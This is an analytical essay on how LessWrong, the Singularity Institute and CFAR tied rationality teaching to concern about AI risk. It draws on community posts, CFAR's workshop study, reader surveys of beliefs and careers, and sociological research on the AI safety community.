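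Yudkowsky had seen that people who believed a flyer would spread rationality and might also help a Friendly AI project were less keen to hand it out than people who believed only that it would spread rationality. The added benefit should have made them keener. Handing out flyers might help raise money to find theorists, who would work out the theory needed before anyone could switch on a Friendly AI. People who pictured switching it on found the early steps dull.

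He wrote openly that one of his motives was to produce rationalists and then "try to recruit some of them". He thought that anything done with an ulterior motive "has to be done with a pure heart", so this could work only if he cared about the rationalist community for its own sake and was willing to let many of its members go elsewhere.

One reader thought this was mathematically impossible, because a person who considers a second goal when making choices can't fully optimise for the first. Yudkowsky answered that the reader was assuming perfect reasoners. He said people often do badly by pursuing a goal directly, as he had when he spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement without getting anywhere. This is a good answer when the two goals call for the same actions, but the reader's objection still applies when they don't, for example if the most useful lesson in reasoning would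 make students doubt the case for Friendly AI.

The ban dismayed another reader, who had been around for only two months, had come for the AI material, and wrote, "Bring it back. Please!" Others thought the Singularity already had too much attention, or that Yudkowsky could stop persuading the public because he needed only one billionaire. The dismayed reader's comment is evidence that some of the people who moved to LessWrong were interested in AI before they arrived.

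The ban was also hard to apply. In a thread where readers listed their unorthodox opinions, one person posted several about AI, and others told him to wait until May. Someone else asked whether the rule covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a nearly perfect predictor has already guessed the choice. Philosophers had discussed it for decades without reference to AI, but on LessWrong the predictor was usually a superintelligence called Omega. One reader proposed a sister site for discussing AI. Salamon, who already worked at the Singularity Institute, thought the idea worth considering, because with it "we could keep a separate rationalist community even after May".

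### The case for many causes

While the ban was in force, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about how to build a community around rationality. *The Craft and the Community* (2009) collects them with short summaries. In one, he compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing it wouldn't fix the underlying problem of poor reasoning. He wanted to find out what one could teach, without mentioning religion, that would improve people's reasoning so much that they gave up religion on their own. He called this raising the "sanity waterline".

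*Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a LessWrong essay from the series, makes the fullest argument for keeping rationality separate from any particular cause. Yudkowsky argued that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, need supporters who reason a little better than usual. He described his own institute as an extreme case. Each cause could therefore teach some general rationality and accept that many of the people it taught would support something else.

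Suppose ten causes each teach 100 people, who then divide evenly among all ten causes. Each cause keeps only ten of its own students but gains ten from each of the other nine, so it ends up with 100 supporters. If each cause taught only the ten people it expected to keep, it would have ten supporters. The arrangement depends on trust, because a cause could take everyone else's students and send none back. Yudkowsky proposed that shared resources stop mentioning any group that did this.

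He also asked each group to stop claiming to be the best cause. Someone about to become president of an organisation had told him that "This is the best thing you can do" had not worked well for it, whereas the X Prize Foundation had great success telling rich people, "Here is a cool thing you can do." A claim to be best needs much more proof and makes people compare the charities they already support unfavourably with the new one. Yudkowsky thought people give from several mental accounts, so hearing about another good cause may increase the total they give.

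In *Church vs. Taskforce*, another post in the series, Yudkowsky imagined local groups that offered the company people get from a church but spent their energy on useful work. In places with too few people for a specialised group, he imagined "15 fellow rationalists trying to spruce up the Earth in their assorted ways", with AI as one cause among several.

A reader objected to the truce years later, when MinibearRex reposted the essay for discussion. The reader argued that if someone believes their project is the best, it is rational for them to promote it and criticise the others, and that a person with a bad project would be the first to propose that nobody compare projects.

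Yudkowsky had asked readers not to argue about which cause was best, but his own teaching made this truce even harder to keep. Elsewhere in the same series, he advised them to spend a little on charity that made them feel good and most of their money wherever they calculated it would do the most good. Readers who followed that advice had to rank causes. He had also taught them a method for doing so, which was to multiply the size of a problem by the difference one person could make, and he had used this calculation to argue for Friendly AI.

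Other causes did not come to recruit on LessWrong. A later commenter under the February announcement wanted the site separated from the Singularity Institute, because a site about "refining the art of human rationality" deserved to stand on its own. Another person suggested inviting other organisations to recruit there instead, and wondered why none had, since Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they were welcome. This person wrote that many LessWrong members had other interests, but that the institute was the only organised cause there. The commenter then promoted Wikimedia.

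### Recruiting next door

The Singularity Institute recruited people through its Visiting Fellows programme, which brought them to work with its staff for two or three months. Muehlhauser joined the institute this way. Salamon advised people who hoped to become fellows in 2009 to work on their rationality. She may have meant this partly to select good researchers, but her advice also gave ambitious readers a practical reason to connect rationality with AI.

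The institute also asked LessWrong's readers for money. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Anissimov (2010) announced in December that Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a software executive, would match donations up to $125,000 until 20 January. Kaj Sotala, a former visiting fellow, copied the appeal to LessWrong. It was addressed to people interested in "optimal philanthropy" and listed the fellowships and a finished draft of a book on rationality among the institute's achievements.

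Readers replied with the amounts they had given. One sent $13,200, a student sent $100, and another gave $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account. At one point, when the institute's counter stood at $8,500, a reader added up the gifts reported in the comments and got about $6,700. If both figures were accurate, LessWrong's readers had given most of the money raised by then.

The $2,700 gift led readers to argue about whether it was rational to give away all one's cash. One reader imagined a donor with a 3 per cent chance of losing his job. The reader valued the gift at 27 units and the hardship at minus 300, so giving was worth 0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300 = 17.19 units, while saving the money was worth about 1. Someone replied that he had chosen numbers that favoured giving. If the hardship were more than about 30 times as bad as the gift was good, saving would be better, and most people would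 consider eviction far worse than that. The real donor had stocks, good credit and helpful relatives, so the example didn't fit. But readers were applying the expected-utility rule they had learned on the site to the question of how much to give an AI charity.

Yudkowsky's statement of February 2009 proves that he intended to recruit, and the institute's fellowships and donor appeals show that it acted on such an intention. The enthusiasm in the comments is weaker evidence of recruitment. Some donors may have learned about AI from the Sequences, while others, like the reader who had begged for the AI posts to return, may have come for those posts. Both groups would leave much the same record on a donations page.

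### CFAR and what it taught

The second attempt began when the Singularity Institute announced on LessWrong that it wanted to spin off a separate organisation for rationality. Early plans included practice exercises for local groups, material for schools and colleges, and an annual conference. Salamon later recalled that the founders had hoped to reach hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort that can't be recovered) that someone who knew little about the subject could teach by reading it aloud to a group.

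By CFAR's first fundraiser in 2012, its founders had mostly moved to intensive workshops for people willing to pay and practise. Salamon liked that the students would also be the customers, because CFAR would then answer to the people it taught. Her founding principles were competence, accurate beliefs and a desire to improve the world. Julia Galef and Michael Smith, known as Val, had joined to create an organisation that favoured no particular cause.

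One technique taught at the workshops came from psychology, where it is called an implementation intention. It is a plan that ties an action to a specific cue:

1. Choose something you mean to do but keep putting off, such as answering difficult emails.
2. Find a definite event that will happen anyway, such as sitting down with your morning coffee.
3. Attach a small action to it: "When I sit down with my coffee, I will open the oldest unanswered message."
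4. Rehearse the sequence in your mind until the event reminds you of the action.

The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found that the plans had a fairly large positive effect on whether people reached their goals. An even simpler CFAR technique addressed people's tendency to call a problem impossible without having tried for five minutes to solve it. Anyone who noticed an important problem was to set a real clock for five minutes and spend the whole time working on it.

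Both techniques work equally well for a nurse, a shopkeeper or an AI researcher, and learning them doesn't give anyone a reason to worry about AI. If CFAR's students became worried, the worry probably came from what they read, their conversations or the people around them.

### A year after the workshop

CFAR tried to measure its effects. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people about a week before they attended a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was just under 27.

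Keys reported each change as an effect size, which is the average change divided by how much people differed from one another at the start. An effect of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people found a technique that helped them | 0.34 | Yes |
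| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Confidence in solving one's problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Correct answer to a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Belief that one can change | 0.07 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |

Participants also reported more motivation at work, but they didn't earn more or work longer hours.

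The puzzle is one of the few direct tests of reasoning in the study. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

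Before the workshop, 34 per cent got the question right, compared with 43 per cent afterwards. Keys gave it to half the participants in the first survey and the other half in the second, so that nobody saw it twice. He was therefore comparing different people, and the nine-point difference could easily have come from chance. He also tested for overconfidence and two other biases, but the samples were too small to detect these biases, let alone show whether the workshop had reduced them.

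The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but Keys thought a larger one would be too expensive, since it meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much attendees would have changed anyway. People may sign up for a workshop when they feel unusually stuck, and most would feel less stuck a year later even without attending. Those who had paid for a workshop and enjoyed it may also have wanted to report that it worked. The 61 who never completed the second survey may have benefited less. If they didn't change at all, the effect on work satisfaction falls from 0.36 to about 0.24.

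Keys discussed all these problems, and some of the changes are too large and consistent for chance to explain. The study is reasonable evidence that participants' lives improved, but weak evidence that the workshop caused the improvement. It did not focus on accurate beliefs or impact on the world, which CFAR also cared about, so it can't show whether CFAR's students became better at judging a question such as the danger from AI.

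### The announcement of December 2016

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, announced that CFAR would try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. She wrote that CFAR cared "a lot" about AI safety, and that the field lacked good collective reasoning more than it lacked supporters. CFAR would concentrate on AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how to think successfully about confusing subjects. She asked readers whether they would rather have poor reasoning skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them.

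CFAR would not try to persuade these people of its own opinions about AI, because Salamon believed that nobody yet had opinions good enough to copy. She called its approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score for probability forecasts. This is the squared difference between the probability a person gives an event and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A reader pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score would mean making forecasts less accurate.

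The same reader had a more serious objection. Suppose an event happens after four people have given it different probabilities:

| Probability given | Brier score: (1 − *p*)² | Logarithmic score: −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | 13.82 |

If an event happens, someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance was far more mistaken than someone who gave it 1 per cent. Their Brier scores hardly differ, but their logarithmic scores clearly do. This matters for existential risk, where much of the disagreement is between people who say 0.1 per cent and people who say 10 per cent. But neither score helps much with the main question, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts after a catastrophe.

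CFAR planned to continue its general workshops. Salamon said that a varied community improved the art of rationality, and that the organisation still needed the income. She had trouble describing the new purpose. Later that month, Zolayvar (2016) began a discussion of CFAR's mission in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. There, Salamon offered "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help putting it more clearly. Her wording closely resembles the ulterior motive with a pure heart that Yudkowsky had described in 2009.

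### Can a teacher of open inquiry take sides?

Some of the strongest objections came from people who had supported CFAR. One was a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended an early training camp in 2011. Commenting on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, he argued that neutrality protected methods that were still at an early stage. If the staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI first, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the kinds of reasoning that supported that priority, and they might never learn from people who thought differently. He didn't mind special seminars for AI researchers, but he objected to giving up everything else.

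He added that someone who works on global warming can check the temperature, but nobody can easily tell whether they are failing to reduce the risk from AI. He had hoped that clear thinking would produce "rationalist tycoons, rationalist Olympians, rationalist professors, rationalist mayors, rationalist DJs", whose success would attract more people to the subject. Instead he saw some happy families, an annual party and a couple of institutes working on problems with no visible results.

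In a comment on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a recent participant wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, although the two shared staff and an office. Another reader agreed that AI safety was important but feared that students would feel more pressure from the community to accept this instead of working it out for themselves. They suggested leaving CFAR as it was and creating a new organisation for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had separated from GiveWell.

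The lawyer's critics answered that people who share a goal can plan together more easily when they all know they share it, and that a neutral CFAR couldn't offer this. They may have been right, but the more plans a group bases on a conclusion, the harder it becomes for any member to reject it, which is what the lawyer had feared.

Another reply credited CFAR with real progress on AI. CFAR's former students led the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and people inspired by CFAR volunteered there. The institute held the conference that led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for AI safety research. This is a respectable achievement, but CFAR was officially neutral at the time, so it is at least as good an argument for staying neutral.

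In her follow-up post, Salamon promised that CFAR would give students the information they would want, even if its staff thought some of it misleading. It would introduce them to good thinkers on any side, let their arguments develop wherever they led, and avoid any method that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This last promise is a useful test for manipulation, which usually stops working when the listener knows its purpose, while good arguments still work.

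These protections depend on the teachers' honesty, but a school can favour a conclusion without anyone being dishonest. Its staff try many lessons and keep those that seem to work. If they can't measure how accurately students reason, and can only see which students go on to work on AI safety, they will tend to keep the lessons that produce such students. The 2015 study failed to measure most of the biases it set out to measure, and CFAR's 2017 impact report concentrated on what its alumni had done for effective altruism. The lawyer's worry was therefore well founded, although nobody has shown that CFAR's lessons changed in this way.

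### What Salamon later said

In the 2016 follow-up, Salamon admitted that she had handled the question of purpose badly, especially with Galef and Smith. She blamed poor planning, not deceit, and expected to do better with a simpler mission.

She was harsher years later, when LessWrong readers quoted CFAR's early promises of a community of tens of thousands. She wrote that its public statements had been "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". Its founders had wanted different things, and CFAR had avoided contradicting supporters who hoped for any of them. She also thought it was a problem that CFAR had taken money from donors concerned about AI while teaching hobbyists who hadn't necessarily come because of AI.

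Salamon still believed that she and her colleagues had sincerely tried to make participants saner and had taught many of them useful skills. But they had also tried to influence what participants did afterwards. She now thought that she and some colleagues had drawn people into ways of finding meaning that left them "easier to influence and control", though she wouldn't have described it like that at the time. Doing this would fail her own 2016 test, since few people would go along with it if they knew how it worked.

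A colleague who worked at CFAR from 2017 to 2021 disagreed with part of this. He had tried hard to describe CFAR honestly and doubted that most of its other statements were as bad as she said. He recalled that the staff tried many times to settle on a purpose and failed, and that several of them were still mainly interested in raising the sanity waterline. Both agree that CFAR never had a purpose everybody shared.

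CFAR was largely dormant for about five years after the pandemic began. In September 2025 Salamon announced two trial workshops on general rationality, one in California that November and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. She also asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "The", which left room for others.

### What pulled them back

Readers played a large part in bringing AI back to LessWrong. Many had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, some of them for the AI posts, and they had to be reminded not to discuss the subject. Once the rule expired, the institute was the only organised cause on the site, with fellowships to offer and matching funds to announce. At CFAR, which already shared offices and donors with MIRI, the leaders drove the move towards AI. Many students had come for other reasons, and some left or stopped donating when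 the leaders made their priorities official.

Neither project's return to AI is much evidence that good reasoning leads people to worry about it. Salamon and Yudkowsky believed AI was dangerous before they taught anyone, so both projects would probably have returned to it whether or not their lessons supported that belief. A better test would be to teach probability and bias to people with no connection to the community and see what they came to believe.

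The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did something close to this from 2011 to 2015, when they ran a forecasting project for an American intelligence agency. About an hour's training in probability made volunteers noticeably more accurate on questions about world events, as measured by the Brier score. The best volunteers became the first superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought human extinction from AI much less likely than the AI specialists did. They had earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within a year or so, and they underestimated AI's progress, so they may be wrong about extinction too. But they had learned to reason with probabilities about as well as anyone has, and most did not become alarmed about AI.

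## What surveys show about readers' beliefs and careers

Muehlhauser read one paragraph about AI on LessWrong and changed his career. Most of the site's readers did not change careers because of AI, judging by the surveys that its members ran in most years from 2009 to 2016. In 2011, 2012 and 2013, AI was not the most common answer when readers named the catastrophe they thought most likely. Even among those who had read most of the Sequences, the majority named something else.

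### What readers thought would go wrong

Scott Alexander ran the early surveys. In 2012 he asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, and offered eight choices. The figures for 2009 come from his *survey results*, and those for 2011 from *2011 Survey Results*. A dash means he published no figure.

| Year | Respondents | Chose unfriendly AI | Most common choice | Median year for the Singularity |
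|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | Bioengineered pandemic, 17.8% | 2080 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | Bioengineered pandemic, 23% | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | Bioengineered pandemic, 22.8% | 2089 |

AI came second in 2011, only 14 votes behind. In 2012 and 2013 it came third, with environmental collapse also ahead of it.

One reader thought the 2011 figures looked bad for the Singularity Institute. About 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5 per cent chose AI. The reader wondered whether the subject was too hard, the institute had explained it badly, or the crowd was right.

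In 2011, 420 respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, and 180 respondents chose AI as the likeliest catastrophe. Even if all 180 were among the 420, the other 240 (57 per cent) had read most of Yudkowsky's essays without reaching that conclusion. The share is higher if anyone who had read less chose AI. The same calculation gives at least 69 per cent for 2012 and 64 per cent for 2013.

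These people may still have worried about AI. Alexander asked which catastrophe was most likely, not which was worst or most worth working on. Someone might give a 6 per cent chance to a plague that killed 90 per cent of humanity and a 5 per cent chance to a hostile superintelligence. They would have to choose the plague, but could sensibly spend their life working on AI, because the plague would leave hundreds of millions of people to rebuild and the superintelligence might leave nobody. A reader made a similar point about the 2012 question, noting that a disaster could kill 95 per cent of people without being an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

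The respondents also estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without any catastrophe of that size. The median was 80 per cent in all four surveys. So the typical respondent thought there was at most a 20 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from AI, and probably a good deal less, since the 20 per cent also covered pandemics, nuclear war and every other cause. That is still a lot of concern by most people's standards.

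The dates are harder to interpret. In 2011 Alexander asked for the year that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, and told people who didn't expect one to leave the answer blank, so the median leaves out the firmest sceptics. In 2013, 441 of the 1,636 respondents gave no year. Some of them may just have skipped the question, but if all of them doubted that the Singularity would ever happen, the median for the whole group would fall between 2089 and 2150.

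The median date was 22 years later in 2013 than in 2009, while the number of respondents grew almost tenfold. People may have become more cautious, or the site may have attracted new readers who were never as excited about the Singularity as the few who came over from Overcoming Bias.

Those early readers leaned towards Yudkowsky. In 2009 Alexander asked whether they preferred Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity or Hanson's, and 85 chose Yudkowsky's. That was 75 per cent of the 114 who had an opinion and 51 per cent of everyone who took the survey. It is perhaps surprising that support for him wasn't higher, since they were answering on a site he had founded, a few months after the debate.

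### Newcomers and long-standing readers

If reading LessWrong made people worry about AI, those who had read it longest should have been the most worried. A member tested this on 822 of the respondents to the 2011 survey and posted the results in the comments on *2011 Survey Results*. The member combined three measures of people's ties to the site: how long they had been there, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their karma, the points other users award for good posts and comments.

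People with stronger ties more often named AI as the most likely catastrophe. They expected the Singularity sooner and were more likely to give a date at all. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. These differences were all statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, but the member didn't say how large they were. With 822 people, even a fairly small difference can reach that level.

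Longtime readers thought it less likely than newcomers did that doctors would ever revive a person frozen today, so they hadn't just become more willing to believe every futuristic idea. Yet they were more likely to have signed up to be frozen themselves. They might have learned to take long shots with large rewards, which Yudkowsky's arithmetic supports doing, or they might just have been better at following through on their decisions.

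The 2013 survey gives less support to the idea that time on the site changes people's minds. Alexander's collaborator Ozy calculated some 800 correlations between the numerical answers and kept only those with less than a one in a thousand chance of arising by accident. Time in the community didn't correlate with anything Ozy found interesting, which suggested to them that it "fail[s] to change people's views". They didn't test the choice of most likely catastrophe, because it wasn't a numerical answer. They did test the probability of reaching 2100, which showed no such link with time in the community. Perhaps reading the Sequences or taking part in discussions matters more than how long ago someone first visited.

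Even a large and reliable difference would have several possible explanations. Suppose 100 people join the site in the same year and 20 of them think AI is the likeliest catastrophe. A few years later, a survey finds that 40 per cent of the respondents who joined that year think so. Any of these could have happened:

- All 100 stayed and answered, and 20 of them had changed their minds. That makes 40 out of 100.
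- Nobody changed their mind, but 50 of the 80 who weren't worried about AI got bored and left. That makes 20 out of 50.
- Nobody changed their mind or left, but only 30 of the 80 bothered to take the survey, while everyone who was worried about AI took it. That also makes 20 out of 50.

The site persuaded people only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people over several years, including those who stopped reading.

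Many people left the site or stopped answering the surveys. Alexander estimated that about 500 of the people who took the 2012 survey had also taken the one in 2011. If he was right, more than half of the 1,090 people who took the 2011 survey did not take the next one. About three quarters of those who had written posts for the main part of the site had taken the earlier survey, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. Comparing new and long-standing readers therefore partly means comparing casual visitors with people who cared enough to stay.

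Alexander also knew people who had more or less built their lives around the community but never took the survey. Some of them mostly went to meetups or used a chat channel and rarely looked at the site.

By 2016 the survey was reaching a different group. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports 2,565 respondents, more than in any earlier year in the table, although LessWrong was then at one of its quietest points. The organisers had invited the "extended community", which included people who had moved on to other blogs and groups, so differences between the 2013 and 2016 results may not reflect changes in anyone's opinion. Many people also skipped questions, and one result about attitudes to cryonics is based on 1,766 answers.

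### Whether long-standing readers reasoned better

CFAR added five questions to the 2012 survey to see whether people with closer ties to LessWrong made fewer of the mistakes psychologists had found in the laboratory. About 1,100 people answered at least one. CFAR measured ties by karma, years on the site, reading of the Sequences, use of the site and meetup attendance, then compared the top third of respondents with the bottom third.

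One question was the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, which CFAR later used in its own study of workshop participants. Another was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, has more days when over 60 per cent of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller one, because percentages vary more in small samples, just as 60 per cent heads is more likely in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. In a third, people chose between $55 today and $75 in 60 days.

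The migraine question had no correct answer. One drug prevented 70 headaches a year for $350, another prevented 50 for $100, and a third prevented 40 for $100. The third drug was a decoy, plainly worse than the second, and its presence tends to make people favour the second. CFAR therefore treated choosing the first drug as a rough sign of resisting the decoy.

| Answer | Earlier studies | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
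|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the Jack, Anne and George puzzle | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Chose the smaller hospital | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Waited for the $75 | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the $350 migraine drug | – | 44% | 57% |

The fifth question tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a guess towards it. People got a random number from 0 to 999, said whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then guessed its height. Among Americans, each extra 100 feet in the random number raised the average guess by about 14 feet. The effect was weaker than in earlier experiments, but strong ties to LessWrong didn't reduce it.

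Intelligence explains little of the gap on the first puzzle, which shrank only from 27 percentage points to 24 when CFAR controlled for scores on intelligence and college admission tests. But some people had probably seen the questions before. One reader thought the site had already discussed the first puzzle, and anybody who had read a lot about biases would recognise the style of question and slow down. CFAR also pointed out that LessWrong might attract people who were already good at avoiding these errors. The comparison with earlier studies is weaker still, because those tested students in other settings, whereas people filling in a survey at home could take as long as they liked.

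The results for calibration were less flattering. A well-calibrated person is right about half the time when they feel 50 per cent sure. In 2012 Alexander asked people to guess the year of Thomas Bayes's birth to within 20 years and to say how confident they were. Only 17 per cent of those who were around 50 per cent confident were right. The roughly 210 people who had been on the site for at least two years and had at least 100 karma did just as badly, and Alexander called the results "atrocious".

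Several readers thought he was being too harsh, because he had asked everyone the same question. If 100 people each say a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and somebody tosses it once, either all 100 predictions come true or none do, although everyone gave the right probability. Bayes was born around 1701, earlier than many people would guess. His essay came out after his death, so hundreds of readers who knew roughly when it appeared could all have assumed he was then in his thirties and guessed a birth year decades too late.

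The same objection applies to the years when the readers did well. In 2011 they estimated the date of Newton's *Principia*. Their average confidence was 34 per cent, and 42 per cent of them were right. That may only mean that the question about Newton was easier than the one about Bayes. In 2014 Alexander asked a series of calibration questions, which is a much better test than a single question. The more involved members came closer to perfect calibration than the full group did, but so did people with high test scores, and nobody checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

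On this evidence, people closely involved with LessWrong probably avoided some standard errors more often, and in 2011 similar people were also more worried about AI. Both differences could come from spending time on the site, which discussed statistics as well as superintelligence, so the surveys don't show that better reasoning produced the worry. A fairer test would compare equally involved readers to see whether those who avoided the errors were more worried about AI.

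### From readers to careers

Few readers gave up as much as Muehlhauser did. In the 2012 survey, 961 people reported how much they had given that year to the Singularity Institute and CFAR. The average was $309, but at least three quarters had given nothing, so a few large donors accounted for nearly all the money. The figures for 2013 were almost the same. Around 40 per cent of respondents in both years were students, and many of the others worked with computers. Only about 3 per cent listed AI as their profession, and some of those were surely doing ordinary AI research.

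Muehlhauser brought readers with him from his blog, Common Sense Atheism. It sent more people to LessWrong than any other blog that respondents named in 2011 and 2013, though only 18 in 2011 and 33 in 2013. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which a scientifically minded Harry investigates magic, brought in far more, accounting for 18 per cent of respondents in 2011 and 24 per cent in 2013. By then only 17 per cent had been around since Overcoming Bias.

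By 2013 many readers thought of themselves as effective altruists. Those who did, and who reported their donations, gave an average of $2,503 a year to charity, compared with $523 for everyone else. One man wrote in the comments that he had nearly called himself an effective altruist but decided against it when he remembered that he had given nothing that year. If others did the same, their choice of label widened the gap between the two groups without changing how much anyone gave.

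In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed a little over 200 people who, in its staff's judgement, were doing valuable work on humanity's long-term future or seemed likely to. It asked which people, organisations and writings had helped them towards that work, and in some of the analysis it gave more weight to respondents whose careers it expected to do the most good. Respondents credited LessWrong, the Sequences, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the Center for Applied Rationality, among other influences.

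This survey is better evidence about careers than any of the LessWrong surveys, because its respondents had made the change themselves. However, they were remembering events from years before and may have given too much credit to a book they loved. A funder had also chosen them based on its own view of what work was valuable, so someone who had read the Sequences, rejected the case about AI and become a nurse was unlikely to receive the questionnaire.

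Suppose 200 people work on AI risk and 80 of them say LessWrong led them to it. That is 40 per cent of the field, so the site looks like a powerful influence. But if 20,000 people had read the site seriously, the same 80 would be 0.4 per cent of its readers, and a career in AI risk would look like a rare result of reading it. The second figure is the one needed to learn how often the study of rationality leads to work on AI risk, and a survey of people in the field can't provide it.

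The LessWrong surveys come closer, since they include many readers who were more worried about pandemics, but they also miss people who read the essays, learned something useful and never came back. Neither kind of survey shows what the 80 would have done otherwise. Some might have reached the subject through science fiction or a computer science degree.

Surveys of effective altruists cover a larger group and suggest that the routes into the movement have changed. LessWrong brought in a larger share of early members than of later ones, more of whom came through friends or through 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. A newcomer to AI safety can now take a course or join a research programme without having read anything about cognitive bias. LessWrong's own surveys from 2022 to 2024 each had only hundreds of respondents, too few and too self-selected to show how most people now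 enter the field.

Nonresponse is also a problem in surveys of specialists. In 2021, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered two questions about how dangerous AI was. The survey's organizer warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. The results would overstate the field's concern if the most worried people were the keenest to answer, and understate it if those people were too busy or too gloomy to reply.

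A survey of AI experts published in 2025 found that many knew a great deal about machine learning but little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about safety were the least worried. The arguments may persuade experts who study them, or experts who aren't worried may see no reason to study them, much as unworried readers may have drifted away from LessWrong. Earlier research had found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing, so they would be unlikely to start learning about AI safety by spending a month reading the Sequences.

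## How outside scholars and critics explain the link

The surveys couldn't show why some of LessWrong's readers came to worry about AI and others didn't. Members usually attribute the worry to the arguments, while outsiders have mostly looked at the group. Sociologists describe a network of forums, funders and prizes through which people learned to see AI in a particular way. Critics of the technology industry trace the worry to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. Scholars of religion compare it with much older beliefs about the end of the world.

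### Forums, funders and prizes

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting a close-knit group of people at AI events who weren't quite part of the mainstream. She began studying them in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums through his FTX Future Fund. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why their work would matter if the community dissolved within a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

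Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, called the AI safety community an "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied how its members sustain it through forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for stricter research standards, describes their method as ethnography, with observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prizes. Such observation can show how an idea spreads through a group, but not how many people encountered it and ignored it.

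Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models. Eventually the student realises that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Each step leads the student to more people who already agree, although nobody has lied to the student.

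The best argument for this explanation is that hardly anybody changed career because of Good's paragraph until institutions, such as the one Muehlhauser joined, could offer them a place. Ahmed also told Hendrix about people who joined without being fully persuaded. Some wore effective altruism merchandise and said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention that something was connected with effective altruism.

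Much of what they studied didn't exist, or barely existed, before 2016:

| Activity | What existed by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Forums | SL4 from 2000, LessWrong from 2009, the Effective Altruism Forum from 2014 |
| Career advice | The Singularity Institute's fellowships; 80,000 Hours from 2011 |
| Forecasting | Informal predictions and surveys; the forecasting site Metaculus opened only in 2015 |
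| Research | Mostly papers from the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford |
| Prizes | Very little; the first AI Alignment Prize came in 2017 |

Institutions explain the field's growth much better than its beginning, because Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about superintelligence when almost nobody would pay them to do it. The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was about half a million dollars, whereas the Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022.

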